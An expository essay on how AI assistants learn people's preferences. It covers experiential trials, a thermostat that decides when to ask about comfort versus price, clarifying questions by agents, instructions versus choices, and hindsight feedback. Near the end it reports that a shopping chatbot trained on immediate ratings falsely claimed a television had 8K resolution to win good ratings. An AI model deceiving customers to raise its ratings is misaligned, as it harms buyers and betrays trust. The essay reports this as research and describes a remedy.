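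SG(0.5) is a convenient way to show people both the best and the worst toolbar. In ten tasks, they use each one five times, and the halving procedure starts with this gamble for every outcome. Comparing it with five other toolbars takes 100 tasks (30 minutes) if people repeat the gamble each time, but only 60 (18 minutes) if they try it once. However, they then have to remember the gamble while they try the other toolbars, so they might need a few reminder tasks.

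After that, it makes sense to let people try whatever they are least able to imagine. Most computer users have seen a single wrong suggestion, but few have searched for the right style in a toolbar of ten icons in similar shades of red. People who tried that toolbar liked it less than people who only imagined using it. For familiar features, a trial may add little. Once people handled a messenger bag, they changed their minds about its size much more than about its pockets.

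Options that people will use often are also good candidates for a trial, because it is hard to imagine how small savings and irritations add up. The trial has to be long enough for them to add up in practice. If Hui and Boutilier are right about the Primed group, a brief training session is too short. Rare but serious problems still need to be described instead.

People may also judge later options against the first ones they try. If all five are poor, an average toolbar will sound excellent. A researcher can reduce this risk by choosing options from across the whole scale and varying their order between people. It would also help to check one of the later conceptual queries by letting people try that option at the end of the session. If their answers often change, five trials weren't enough.

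An exercise like Hamilton and Thompson's, in which people think about how to achieve a goal before they read a description, may be a substitute for a trial that takes even less time and effort. The Robert H. Smith School of Business adds that just giving people more information about the product wasn't enough. For the font toolbar, researchers could ask people to think through every click needed to make a phrase bold, red and italic before they answer a conceptual query. This would take a minute or two, and researchers could try it before building a working toolbar.

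## When should an assistant ask, if people answer best just after an experience?

Hui and Boutilier had to fit every trial into a session of an hour or two. An assistant that works for someone over months can use everyday situations as trials, asking its questions during them or just after. Perrault and Boutilier (2019) formalized this idea in *Experiential Preference Elicitation for Autonomous Heating and Cooling Systems*.

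At each step in their model, the assistant can ask the person questions, and then it takes an action, which changes the situation. Answering takes her less effort, and her answers are more accurate, when a question concerns a situation she is in or was in recently. The assistant therefore has to plan its questions and actions together, because its actions determine which questions she can answer well later.

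### A thermostat that asks about money

Their example is a house where the price of electricity changes from hour to hour. Few people want to follow the price all day, so it makes sense to let a program control the heating and cooling. But the program needs information about how much comfort the resident would give up to save money.

It finds out with relative value queries, which ask how much more one situation is worth than another. For example, it might ask Ana how much she would have to save on electricity to accept a house one degree warmer for the next hour. Her answers are in dollars, not on the 0-to-1 scale. They give only differences in value, but that is enough to find the best plan, because adding the same amount to the value of every situation wouldn't change which plan is best.

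Perrault and Boutilier considered other questions. It is hard to say what keeping the house at a certain temperature and humidity for two hours is worth. Asking Ana which setting she wants makes her weigh comfort against price herself, which is the job she was trying to hand over. A yes-or-no comparison would be easier for her than a relative value query, but the program would have to do more complicated calculations. The relative value query makes her give a number, which Hui and Boutilier had avoided, although most people find a sum of money easier to name than a probability.

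### How memories fade in the model

Each answer is the true difference in value plus a random error. The typical size of the error, which the paper calls noise, is

noise = 0.05 + 0.05 × (D + M)

The first 0.05 is a fixed part that applies even to the easiest question. D is the distance between the two situations in the question, which is the sum of their differences in indoor temperature, outdoor temperature and so on. M is the distance to the most helpful situation the person remembers. For each past hour, the model adds the distances from that hour's situation to the two in the question, then multiplies the sum by 1.01 for every hour since. M is the smallest result.

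Suppose Ana's house is at 18°C now, and one degree counts as one unit of distance. (The paper doesn't give its units.) The table shows the noise in her answers to three questions about one extra degree.

| Question | Her experience | D | M | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18°C or 19°C? | At 18°C now | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | $0.15 |
| 25°C or 26°C? | At 25°C 100 hours ago | 1 | 1.01¹⁰⁰ × (0 + 1) ≈ 2.7 | $0.24 |
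| 25°C or 26°C? | Never above 18°C | 1 | 7 + 8 = 15 | $0.85 |

If the errors are independent, it would take 32 answers about the unfamiliar temperature to match the accuracy of one answer about the present. Forgetting also seems too fast in the model. After about eleven days, Ana's memory of 25°C is no more useful than if she had never felt it, yet people can remember a heatwave from last summer.

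The cost of a question follows the same formula, plus an extra charge that is highest when the two situations are so similar that they are hard to tell apart. With the printed constants, no question can cost less than about $0.47, but questions in the simulation cost $0.32 to $0.35 on average. The program probably differed from the printed formula in some detail.

### When is a question worth its cost?

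The assistant should ask only if the value of information, the expected improvement in its decisions, outweighs the burden of the question. In the word-completion example, this rule mainly excluded questions that took too long. Here, whether a question is worth asking also depends on when the assistant asks it.

Suppose an extra degree costs $0.30 an hour and is worth either $0.20 or $0.60 an hour to Ana, with equal probability. Without asking, the program should provide the extra degree, which gains $0.10 an hour on average. With a perfect answer from Ana, it would provide the degree only if the value were $0.60, gaining $0.30 half the time, or $0.15 on average. The answer is therefore worth $0.05 for every hour in which the decision comes up.

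Noise makes her answer less valuable. With the error in the first row of the table, her answer is worth about 3.5 cents an hour, so a question that costs $0.32 pays for itself after about nine hours. With the error in the second row, it is worth 1.9 cents an hour and the question takes about 17 hours to pay off. With the error in the third row, it is worth only about a hundredth of a cent an hour, because an answer that is typically off by $0.85 hardly ever justifies a different decision. The program would then do better to wait and ask only if the house gets warm.

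Each answer affects the estimates for many situations at once, so Perrault and Boutilier's program couldn't calculate the value this simply. It simulated ten possible answers to a question, worked out the best plan for the next 50 hours after each one, and averaged the improvement. But this method ignores the possibility that one answer will make later questions more useful.

### Six weeks in a simulated house

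Perrault and Boutilier tested the program on simulated residents, using temperature and heating data from Texas. Once an hour, for 1,000 hours, the program considered asking the resident to compare the likely results of its best and second-best actions. The total reward in the table is the value of the resident's comfort minus the costs of electricity and of answering questions.

| Strategy | Questions | Total reward |
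|---|---|---|
| Knows the preferences perfectly | 0 | $1,248 |
| Asks only when the value exceeds the cost | about 180 | $892 |
| Asks every hour for the first 200 hours | 200 | $861 |
| Asks every hour | 1,000 | $664 |
| Never heats or cools | 0 | $514 |

The program that asked every hour controlled the house slightly better than the selective one, at about $1,012 to $950 before counting the cost of questions. But its questions cost the resident $348, compared with $58 for the selective program, so it did worse overall. The selective program asked 44 of its questions in the first 100 hours and fewer and fewer after that.

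Its lead over the program that asked everything at the start was small, but it grew when Perrault and Boutilier discounted later rewards by 1% an hour, to $65 against $55. At that rate, though, comfort a week from now counts less than a fifth as much as comfort today, and few people are that impatient about their heating.

A separate 1,500-hour simulation went from winter to summer and back to the same winter weather. The quality of the programs' decisions fell by about 17% when summer came, because they had learned little about hot weather. The selective program responded by asking more questions. The program that asked everything at the start had no questions left and did badly all summer. When winter returned, the selective program didn't step up its questions again, because it still had the earlier answers. Keeping those answers helped because the simulated residents' memories of winter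 had faded almost completely by then.

### What the simulation took for granted

Perrault and Boutilier simulated people's answers, assuming that recent experience makes answers easier to give and more accurate. The simulation shows what a program should do if that assumption is right. The assumption gets some support from findings that people with artificial feet judge stiffness more consistently than the specialists watching them, but those findings don't show how fast accuracy declines after an experience. The rate of 1% an hour is the same figure the model uses for people's impatience. It isn't based on measurements of memory, and there is no obvious reason why the two rates should be equal.

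The model also assumes that answers are right on average, even in unfamiliar situations. That is doubtful, since the people who rated messenger bags on a screen consistently overrated the large size. Asking again doesn't correct this kind of error, so experience may be worth more than the model implies.

The results offer little evidence about choosing the right moment to ask, which was the point of the model. The selective program's questions were, on average, about as burdensome to answer as those of the program that asked every hour, and Perrault and Boutilier conclude that its advantage came largely from asking more valuable questions rather than less burdensome ones. Since all the programs asked only about situations one step away, none had to decide whether to put off a question until summer.

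The simulation also did not include an ordinary thermostat for comparison. The residents' favourite temperatures ranged from 18°C to 22°C before an adjustment for the weather, so a thermostat fixed at 20°C might have done much better than no heating or cooling. Without that comparison, it is hard to judge how much the questions were worth.

*It is too Hot* (Alan, Shann and colleagues, 2016) describes a similar four-week trial in 30 British homes, with prices that changed every half hour. Two of the three thermostats learned from the temperatures people chose at different prices. They didn't ask questions, but people made each adjustment in response to conditions they were feeling at that moment. People managed to respond to the prices and stay comfortable. Treating their answers as noisy can be awkward, though, because with one design people sometimes had to press the button several times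 to change the temperature by half a degree. The researchers couldn't tell which thermostat led to better temperature choices, since weather and insulation also affected those choices.

### Creating an experience in order to ask about it

If Ana has never lived at 25°C, the program could heat the house to 25°C and then ask her about it. This uses electricity and might make her evening uncomfortable, so the program should consider both when deciding whether to ask.

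Such a detour can be worth a large sacrifice. In an example from Perrault and Boutilier, only one of many situations is any good for the person. One question would reveal which, but the assistant can ask it only in a special situation that takes a large sacrifice to reach. Without going there, the assistant will almost certainly never find the good situation. A single visit lets the person enjoy the good situation indefinitely, so a large enough reward justifies the detour, however great the sacrifice.

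Their heating program never makes such detours, and they acknowledge that it would do badly if detours were necessary. It chooses the action that seems best for now and asks about whatever is nearby. Most people would probably want this from a thermostat. The calculation weighs a resident's discomfort against later gains, but she may also object to being experimented on in her own home, and the program would have to ask her about that first.

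### Early answers or informed answers?

Developers of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, now use much the same rule to decide when to ask a question. *Value of Information* (2026) describes an agent that asks its best question only if the expected benefit exceeds a fixed penalty for asking. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) explicitly builds on earlier work on utility elicitation.

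In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) tested the rule on simulated cooking tasks where users had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Their program satisfied about half of the preferences, almost as many as a program that always asked, while asking one-eleventh as many questions. In a separate test on ambiguous questions, it asked for clarification less often when users could correct its answers afterwards. A correction has the advantage of an experiential query, since the user reacts to a real result, but relying on corrections works only when mistakes are easy to undo.

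Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how the value of an answer changes during a task in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*. They removed a piece of information from the instructions and supplied it after the agent had done 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the work. In some tasks the missing piece was the goal, such as what kind of report to write, and in others it was an input, such as which data to use. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded in a set of short tasks.

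| When the information arrived | Missing goal | Missing input |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% of the work | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

The benefit of learning the goal may not always fall steeply as work proceeds. In a set of software repairs, learning the goal after 90% of the work still raised success from 46% to 71%, and in a set of office tasks the timing made no clear difference. Three models, since replaced by newer ones, could choose when to ask. Two of them asked their first question about halfway through on average, and the third never asked.

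People may answer better once they have seen some of the work, but by then their answers may be of little use. Gulati and colleagues always supplied the correct information, so their experiment doesn't account for people discovering what they want along the way. In the short tasks, knowing the goal added 38 percentage points after 10% of the work and 10 points after 30%. By these figures, if a wrong answer does no harm, asking at 10% is better than asking at 30% when the early answer has more than about a 26% chance of being right, even if the later answer is certain to be right.

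The trade-off is much easier for an assistant that controls the temperature in a house, because it makes a new decision every hour. If it postpones a question, the person loses only some comfort or money in the meantime. For a report or a program, showing the person a rough sketch before doing most of the work might give them some of the experience while their answer is still useful.

A busy person may also take a while to reply. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person's attention, with separate penalties for notifying her, for her answer and for each period a task is delayed. Agents with other work can have a reason to ask earlier. If Ana checks her messages in one hour out of four, a question waits four hours on average. An agent with six hours of other work that asks at once will usually have its answer before it runs out of things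 to do, while one that asks only when it is stuck will have to wait. In 864 simulated cases, a policy that estimated how pairs of tasks delay each other had a total penalty 18% to 31% lower on average than three standard rules for when to ask. But the model assumes that Ana's answers are always right, so answering before she has seen any of the work does not make them worse.

### Which interruptions do people accept?

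The moment when someone's opinion is freshest can be a bad time to ask for it. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) observed 15 professional programmers for five days while an assistant offered to help improve their code. The programmers took up 52% of the offers made just after they had saved finished work to the project's history, but only 31% of those made just after they had rejected an edit by the AI. They dismissed 62% of the offers that followed a rejected edit, and one programmer said those offers felt like advertising.

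Someone who has just rejected an edit knows what she disliked about it, so by Perrault and Boutilier's reasoning this should be an ideal time to ask. But the assistant in the study offered more suggestions instead of asking what was wrong with the last one. A single question such as "too long, or wrong approach?" might have annoyed people less. The study also included only 39 offers after rejected edits.

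An earlier study of programmers, *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), also found that timing matters. People responded to 53% of an assistant's 398 interventions, ignored 35% and found 12% disruptive. They responded to 67% of those that came when they ran their program and could see whether it worked. But a pause in the work wasn't always a good time to intervene. Interventions after each completed block of code came too often, and people ignored about half of them.

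People also find questions more tiring when they seem unnecessary, which Perrault and Boutilier's formula leaves out. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) had two annotators compare conversations in which customer-service agents had asked the same number of questions. In about three-quarters of their judgments, the more tiring conversation was the one whose questions were less worth asking, for instance because the user had already given the answer or the agent could have looked it up. The length of the questions hardly mattered.

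Limiting the agents to one question reduced the burden by 73%, and they kept 49% of the benefit of asking. With two questions, the burden fell by 52% and they kept 71% of the benefit; with three, it fell by 36% and they kept 80%. The best limit depends on how well a model asks. In one set of telephone-support tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 questions on average and gained 32 points from them, while the much older GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 and gained 5.5 points.

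The customers in that study were simulated, as were the users in most of this recent work. This is a serious weakness in research on interruption, because a simulated person has no real activity to interrupt. *Design and Evaluation of Generative Agent-based Platform for Human-Assistant Interaction Research* (2025) used simulated residents to repeat a field study of when people are willing to talk to a smart speaker. The simulated residents agreed to talk at different rates from the real people, although the match was better for activities that need concentration.

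*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (Xuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extended the same platform to train an assistant on 1,000 simulated people, whose preferences included when they wanted to hear from it. The assistant then adapted to each real user from simple feedback. In a test with 34 people, satisfaction and trust rose as it adapted. This seems a sensible use of simulation, since real users can correct what the simulated ones got wrong. But real users still experience the early mistakes, and people often switch off an assistant that interrupts at bad times.

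For heating, researchers have already asked real people frequent questions in the moment. In *Humans-as-a-sensor for buildings* (2020), people on a university campus wore smartwatches that vibrated at set times and showed questions about how they would like the temperature, light and noise to change, with three options for each. Each response took less than 15 seconds, and the total over the study was 20 to 40 minutes. At 15 seconds each, the 180 questions in Perrault and Boutilier's simulation would take 45 minutes over six weeks. But a thermostat that has to weigh comfort against the cost of electricity needs people to name a price for one degree, which is harder than tapping "warmer".

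## Do people's instructions or their choices tell an AI assistant more?

An AI assistant usually works from instructions that people type, such as "keep it short", or from a settings page they fill in. Few people have ever told it how much one degree of warmth is worth to them. The assistant could also learn from what they choose. A person's stated preference is what she says she wants, and her revealed preference is what her choices or ratings imply she wants.

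The studies that compare instructions with choices for AI assistants don't include hands-on use. People choose between described options, such as two lotteries or two emails they might want help with, or they rate a reply on the screen. Choosing between descriptions is more concrete than writing instructions, but it is still a conceptual query. Reading a reply is closer to experience, though nobody in these studies had to follow the advice or send the email. If choices turn out to be more informative than instructions, that shows how well people know, and can explain, what drives their decisions, but not that experience is better than imagination.

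### Thirteen choices against a paragraph

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) give the example of a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent may buy a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover, which the traveller would have refused but didn't think to rule out.

In their experiment, 267 participants, all in the United States, chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them in similar pairs. They could look back at their choices while writing, and had to spend at least 60 seconds on the instructions. The agent's decisions could affect their bonus, so they had a reason to write useful instructions. They then made their own choices in 13 new pairs, without knowing that the researchers would use these to check the agents.

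For each person, the researchers set up one agent that saw only the 13 choices and another that saw only the instructions. Both used Claude Opus 4.5, a leading language model at the time. The table also shows results for agents given other information.

| What the agent had to go on | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two choices between easy pairs | 68% |
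| The person's own instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The gap between choices and instructions is small but statistically clear (p < 0.001). Two hard choices were enough to match a person's whole prompt, as were two choices the researchers had designed to reveal inconsistent attitudes to risk. Two easy choices weren't enough, presumably because nearly everyone answers them the same way.

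The test favoured choices in one respect. Seven of the 13 new pairs were old ones with larger stakes or slightly different numbers, so an agent that knew the old choices could often repeat its answer to the most similar question. But the gap was about as wide (70% against 66%) on the other six pairs, where the researchers had changed the odds more, so copying can't fully explain it.

### Why the prompts fell short

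The instructions that Claude wrote did about as well as the choices, so a written description can contain nearly everything useful in 13 choices. People's own instructions contained less and were shorter, averaging 239 characters (roughly 40 words) compared with 1,546 characters for Claude's. Words like "highest" and "chance" were five times as frequent in people's instructions as in Claude's, while "expected" and "value" were seven times as frequent in Claude's.

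Ellis and Huang conclude that people have trouble putting their preferences into words. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't rule out other explanations. People may not have known their preferences, in which case better writing wouldn't have helped. Or they may have known them but stopped writing after two sentences. Claude had neither problem, because it worked from the record and didn't stop early. One way to find out would be to show people Claude's description of them. If they recognised themselves in it, their difficulty was probably with the writing, but if they rejected it even though it predicted their choices well, they probably didn't know their own preferences.

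The skill of the writer also matters. When the researchers repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4, it predicted correctly only 71% of the time using instructions it wrote itself, no better than with people's own, but 74% of the time using Claude's. *Agentic Interactions*, a study of AI agents that act on people's behalf, reports that people also differ widely in "machine fluency", the ability to instruct an agent so that it pursues one's own aims.

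Prompts did worst for people whose choices don't follow a simple rule. Suppose someone prefers $30 for sure to an 80% chance of $40, but prefers a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair is the first with both chances divided by four, so under expected utility theory she should choose the same way in both. Three-quarters of the participants showed at least one reversal of this general kind. Each extra reversal went with a drop in accuracy of 4.1 percentage points for the prompt agent and 2.6 points for the agent that saw choices. It takes more self-knowledge to write "I'm cautious unless everything on offer is a long shot" than to write "I'm cautious."

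### Does everyone do better with choices?

The agent that saw choices did better for 46% of people, the prompt agent did better for 28%, and they tied for the rest. The two agents made different predictions in only about a quarter of cases, or roughly three questions per person, so a single lucky answer could decide which did better. If choices had the same small advantage for everybody, luck alone would produce a split of about 48%, 30% and 22%, which is close to what Ellis and Huang found. Their result on reversals is better evidence that people really differ, and this split alone is not enough to conclude that a quarter of people should write instructions.

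The researchers also asked people which of the two agents they wanted to decide for them. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the one that did better, which isn't significantly more than guessing (p = 0.133). Always picking the agent that saw choices would have been right 62% of the time. Luck had so much influence on which agent did better that nobody could have predicted it very well. People's expectations were still far from the actual results. Those who picked the agent that saw their prompt expected it to do better, but on average it did worse. Those who picked the agent that saw their choices greatly overestimated its advantage.

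When people's written instructions conflicted with their choices, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49% of the time. The accuracy figures imply that the choices were right in about 56% of conflicts for Claude, so favouring the instructions probably made it slightly less accurate. Favouring them may still be the right policy in ordinary life, because people sometimes write instructions to change their habits. Someone who clicks on every celebrity story may sincerely want to see fewer of them, and an assistant couldn't learn that from her clicks.

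### Which emails do people want help with?

Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, compared choices with a simpler kind of statement, a ranking. Fifty people who handle email at work read descriptions of messages in pairs and chose which one they would rather have an AI system draft a reply to. The messages differed in urgency, the effort needed to reply, the sender's importance and whether the request was routine.

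Across 750 comparisons, people mostly wanted help with replies that took effort, and urgency made no overall difference. Yet people ranked urgency first when the researchers asked them afterwards what mattered. A rule based on those rankings predicted 57.7% of the choices, slightly worse than a rule that weighted all four features equally (58.9%). A rule based on the choices predicted 61.3%.

Lai and colleagues call this a complete inversion of preferences, which is too strong. People ranked urgency and effort almost equally, with average ranks of 2.06 and 2.18, but the researchers turned these ranks into weights of 40% and 30%. They also tested the choice-based weights on the same comparisons they had used to derive them. Still, people do seem to have overrated urgency. The researchers suggest that a deadline is easier to remember than a tedious reply, and a more respectable reason for wanting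 help.

### What people reward in a reply

PRISM, described by Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, is the main public source of data on replies that people have actually read. The researchers asked 1,500 people to show on sliders how important it was to them that a language model be factual, creative, safe and so on. Most then had about six conversations with language models. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and the person rated every answer on a scale from "terrible" to "perfect". Participation took 70 minutes on average.

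People's slider ratings were only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for preferring a particular reply. This may be partly because almost everyone wants the same things. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness all averaged between 86 and 89 out of 100, which makes it hard to tell one person from another.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) looked at the gap more closely in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, using 29,347 replies rated by 1,396 of these people. If Ana puts creativity above her other priorities, she should give extra marks to creative replies. But to test this, researchers have to decide which replies are creative.

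The researchers first judged each quality by features a computer can measure in the text, such as varied vocabulary for creativity, and numbers and capitalised words for factuality. By these measures, people's priorities made no difference to their ratings (an average effect of 0.00 points). Priorities did matter when the researchers used other participants' opinions of the model that wrote the reply. For each standard deviation of extra priority a person gave a quality, a model that was one standard deviation stronger on that quality got about 0.85 more points out of 100.

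So when Ana says she wants creative replies, she seems to mean something that other readers recognise but a count of different words doesn't capture. The result of zero reflects the quality of the measures as much as people's self-knowledge. For example, the count of numbers and capitalised words had almost nothing to do with whether people found a reply factual. The effect disappeared when Chen and colleagues matched each priority with the wrong quality, which suggests that the 0.85 reflects more than a general liking for good models, even though models that were strong on one quality tended to be strong on all of them.

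Still, 0.85 points is small compared with the effect of length, which none of the sliders covered. A reply one standard deviation longer got 5.56 more points. People's relative priorities on the sliders didn't predict how much they cared about length, but the comments they could write after each conversation did. People who had asked for shorter replies in other conversations gave length less weight, while those who had asked for more detail gave it more. This was true even when the researchers used only comments from earlier conversations.

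But the requests weren't a perfect guide. By the study's estimates, someone who asked for shorter replies in half of her other conversations would still have rated longer replies higher, though by less than half as much as most people did. Her requests and ratings could still be consistent, because the models had instructions to keep replies to about 50 words. Even a "long" reply was short, and she may have been objecting to padding. She also wrote her comments after reading several replies, so they don't show that she could have given the same instruction before she started.

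The personal information the researchers tried did little to help predict which reply a person would prefer. A model that treated everyone alike put 65.8% of pairs in the right order. No kind of personal information added more than 0.13 percentage points, or about one more correct pair in 770, and the sliders gave no detectable improvement. A better general model, with no personal information, added 1.11 points. *PRISM-X* (2026), which brought back 530 of the participants, also found only marginal gains from training on an individual's data.

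Chen and colleagues found stable differences between people, especially in how much they reward length, but six conversations are too few to measure one person's tastes. When the researchers split each person's conversations in half, the estimates from the two halves were almost uncorrelated (a correlation of 0.02).

In the lottery experiment, by contrast, 13 choices improved predictions by nine points. All of those choices were about risk, and the new questions closely resembled the old ones. People in PRISM might discuss abortion in one conversation and their job in the next, so each rating is less useful for predicting the following one.

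### An interview instead of a form

An assistant can also ask people questions and let them answer in their own words. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) tested this approach, which they call generative active task elicitation (GATE), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*. GPT-4 interviewed people for five minutes, choosing each question based on their earlier answers, and then used the transcript to predict their decisions. Depending on the version, it asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or invented examples for people to judge.

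The interviews covered three subjects: which online articles people would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and what a valid email address looks like. For comparison, other people spent up to five minutes writing a prompt or, for the articles only, marking real articles as interesting or not. The study had 388 participants, with 19 to 31 for each method and subject.

The researchers scored each method by the probability that the model gave to people's actual answers on a set of test cases, with extra credit for learning quickly. Open questions did significantly better than written prompts when the task involved articles or email addresses, and about as well when it involved the stolen bread. They also did better than marking real articles. After the full five minutes, the interviews were still generally ahead, but not always by a significant margin, so their clearest benefit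 is getting useful information sooner. People found the interviews no more mentally demanding than writing a prompt, and often less so, especially when they only had to say yes or no or judge an example.

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) gave a less favorable count in an earlier version of the paper. Interviews did better than prompts in seven of ten comparisons when speed was taken into account, and in six of ten when only the final result was considered.

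The study also shows that prompts fall short because people leave out cases they haven't thought of, and don't realise it. Those who wrote prompts about articles rated how well they had covered the subject at 5.3 out of 7, but at only 3.9 after they saw the test articles. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one that ended in ".edu". That person probably only needed to see an example, not to become a better writer. Many of the sweater shoppers also needed to see examples before they could state a preference.

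Interviews have their own failures. One user told Mixtral, an open model from the same period, that they loved post-apocalyptic fiction, and the model was still asking about the subject more than ten questions later. When the user asked to talk about running instead, Mixtral asked about articles on how running builds resilience in a post-apocalyptic scenario.

More time may not solve the problem either. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) compares hour-long interviews of 46 people with their decisions in 25 moral and personal dilemmas. The researchers concluded that interviews bring out people's traits but not the rules they use to decide.

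Words are more informative than examples for articles, because a statement like "I play tennis and read a lot about it" applies to thousands of articles, while a yes to one tennis article doesn't reveal whether the person liked the sport, the player or the headline. For lotteries, choices are more informative than words, because a single hard choice can reveal something about a person's attitude to risk that few people could express in a sentence.

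### How much time does each method take?

Of these studies, only GATE gave every method the same amount of time. Ellis and Huang's sessions averaged 27 minutes, including both sets of choices, the prompt and a series of other tests, but they don't report how long the choices alone took. If each choice took 33 seconds, the estimate used earlier for Hui and Boutilier's conceptual questions, two would take about a minute and all 13 about seven minutes. Answering two well-chosen questions would then take about as long as the 60-second minimum for writing a prompt and be about as useful.

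People spent 70 minutes on PRISM for a gain of only 0.13 points, but most of that time went on conversations, which a regular user has anyway. An assistant that learns from ordinary use takes little or no extra time, though it may need many more than six conversations to learn much.

### What can be stated, and what has to be shown

People can state a preference well when it concerns something they can name and the assistant can recognise, such as a topic, a format or an ingredient to avoid. They have to state some things, because their choices would never reveal them. For example, an assistant can't infer from Ana's past behaviour that she has just become a vegetarian, or that it must never upload her private files.

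People mostly have to show through their choices how much of one good thing they would give up for another. "Short but complete" is a sensible instruction, but it doesn't specify how many extra words a missing detail is worth. Ana can easily tell her word completer that she dislikes wrong suggestions, but to decide when to show a guess, it needs numbers she probably can't give it, such as 0.4 for the value of silence and 0.75 for a partly right word. A general word such as "creative" roughly describes the kind of reply a person wants, but she may have to point to a few replies before the assistant knows what she means.

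How much of a preference can be put into words also depends on the subject. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a group's taste written criteria can capture. Across 42 tasks, such as predicting which academic papers win prizes, they compared predictions based on the best criteria they could find with those of a model trained directly on the texts. The criteria captured at least 85% of the preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, but only 61% to 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. The researchers studied shared taste and treated individual taste as noise. They also used computers to search systematically for criteria, so someone describing her own taste in five minutes will probably leave out more.

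A designer could combine the methods by having an assistant ask a few hard questions, write a description of the person from her answers, and let her correct it. The lottery experiment suggests that such a description loses little of what the choices reveal, and she could add anything her choices don't show. But Ellis and Huang didn't let people edit the descriptions Claude wrote, so we don't know whether corrections would help. Someone who likes to think of herself as bold, for example, might make an accurate description wrong.

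## Does feedback given after the outcome teach an assistant more?

PRISM's participants rated each reply as soon as they had read it. A participant who asked which laptop to buy would have been rating how good the advice sounded, because they had not bought the laptop yet. Most of the feedback developers use to train assistants has the same limit. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate replies, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and developers train the assistant to produce replies that the second model scores highly.

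An immediate rating is fine for a joke, since reading it is the whole experience. The value of advice depends on what happens when somebody follows it, so an immediate rating of advice reflects predicted utility, and people base that prediction largely on what the assistant told them. A badly written conceptual query may mislead people by accident, but training on immediate ratings rewards any description that makes the outcome sound better than it will be.

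### Foresight and hindsight

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking for the rating later. It distinguishes a conversation's foresight value, the utility a person expects given what she believes when it ends, from its hindsight value, the expected utility given an independent estimate of the facts.

In one of their examples, a customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution (a very sharp picture). Televisions A and C both have 8K and cost $1,860 and $1,438. Television B costs $1,010, and its listing doesn't give the resolution. Only the shop's chatbot can see these details. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings told the customer that B had 8K, and the customer bought it. A chatbot trained with hindsight recommended C.

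Suppose Ana is the customer, and B has a 30% chance of being an 8K television. Buying it is worth 1 to her if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't. If the chatbot tells her the truth, buying B has an expected value of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so she doesn't buy it. If the chatbot assures her that B has 8K and she becomes 95% certain, the foresight value rises to 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. She buys B, saves $428 and gives the chatbot a good rating. The hindsight value is still −0.4, because the chance that B has 8K is still 30%.

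### Why false hopes stop paying

Liang and colleagues simulate the outcome, because waiting until thousands of people had lived with their purchases would be slow, and giving them bad advice on purpose would be unethical. A language model plays the customer and decides what to buy. A model then predicts how the purchase turns out, and the simulated customer rates the conversation given that result.

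The method requires the prediction to be independent of the conversation, for example because the predicting model isn't given the transcript. The chatbot's claims can then affect whether the customer buys B, but not what she finds when she opens the box. A false promise leads to a bad purchase and a low rating, so training no longer favors it.

Even a mediocre simulator removes the reward for lying, because its mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot said. Liang and colleagues tested this with Llama-2-7B, a small language model. Their utility score is −1 for a product that fails the customer's requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid. When the chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, its simulated customers were almost perfectly satisfied (0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1), but their average utility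 was −0.71. Hindsight training raised utility to 0.18 with a simulator ten times the chatbot's size, and still raised it to 0.12 when the small model simulated the outcomes itself.

A simulator's mistakes can also do harm without the chatbot lying. If the simulator wrongly predicts that an expensive brand never breaks down, training will teach the chatbot to recommend that brand.

The customer also learns only about the product she bought. In one test, two dishwashers had the adjustable racks a customer needed, one for $950 and one for $770. The hindsight chatbot mentioned only the $950 one, and the customer paid $180 more than she had to. She never found out about the cheaper one, so a customer in her position during training would have had no reason to give a lower rating.

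### What shoppers thought before and after

Liang and colleagues then tested two chatbots on 200 people, using ten shopping scenarios. They had trained both from Llama-3-8B, another small model, one on immediate feedback and the other with hindsight. In each scenario, ten people used each chatbot. Participants received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could ask the chatbot about that feature and about prices. They decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, which gave the regret rate.

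| | Immediate-feedback chatbot | Hindsight chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The chatbots' first ratings differ by 0.05, which is well within what chance produces with 100 people per chatbot, so a company that compared them by those ratings would have thought them equally good. The second ratings differ by more than a point.

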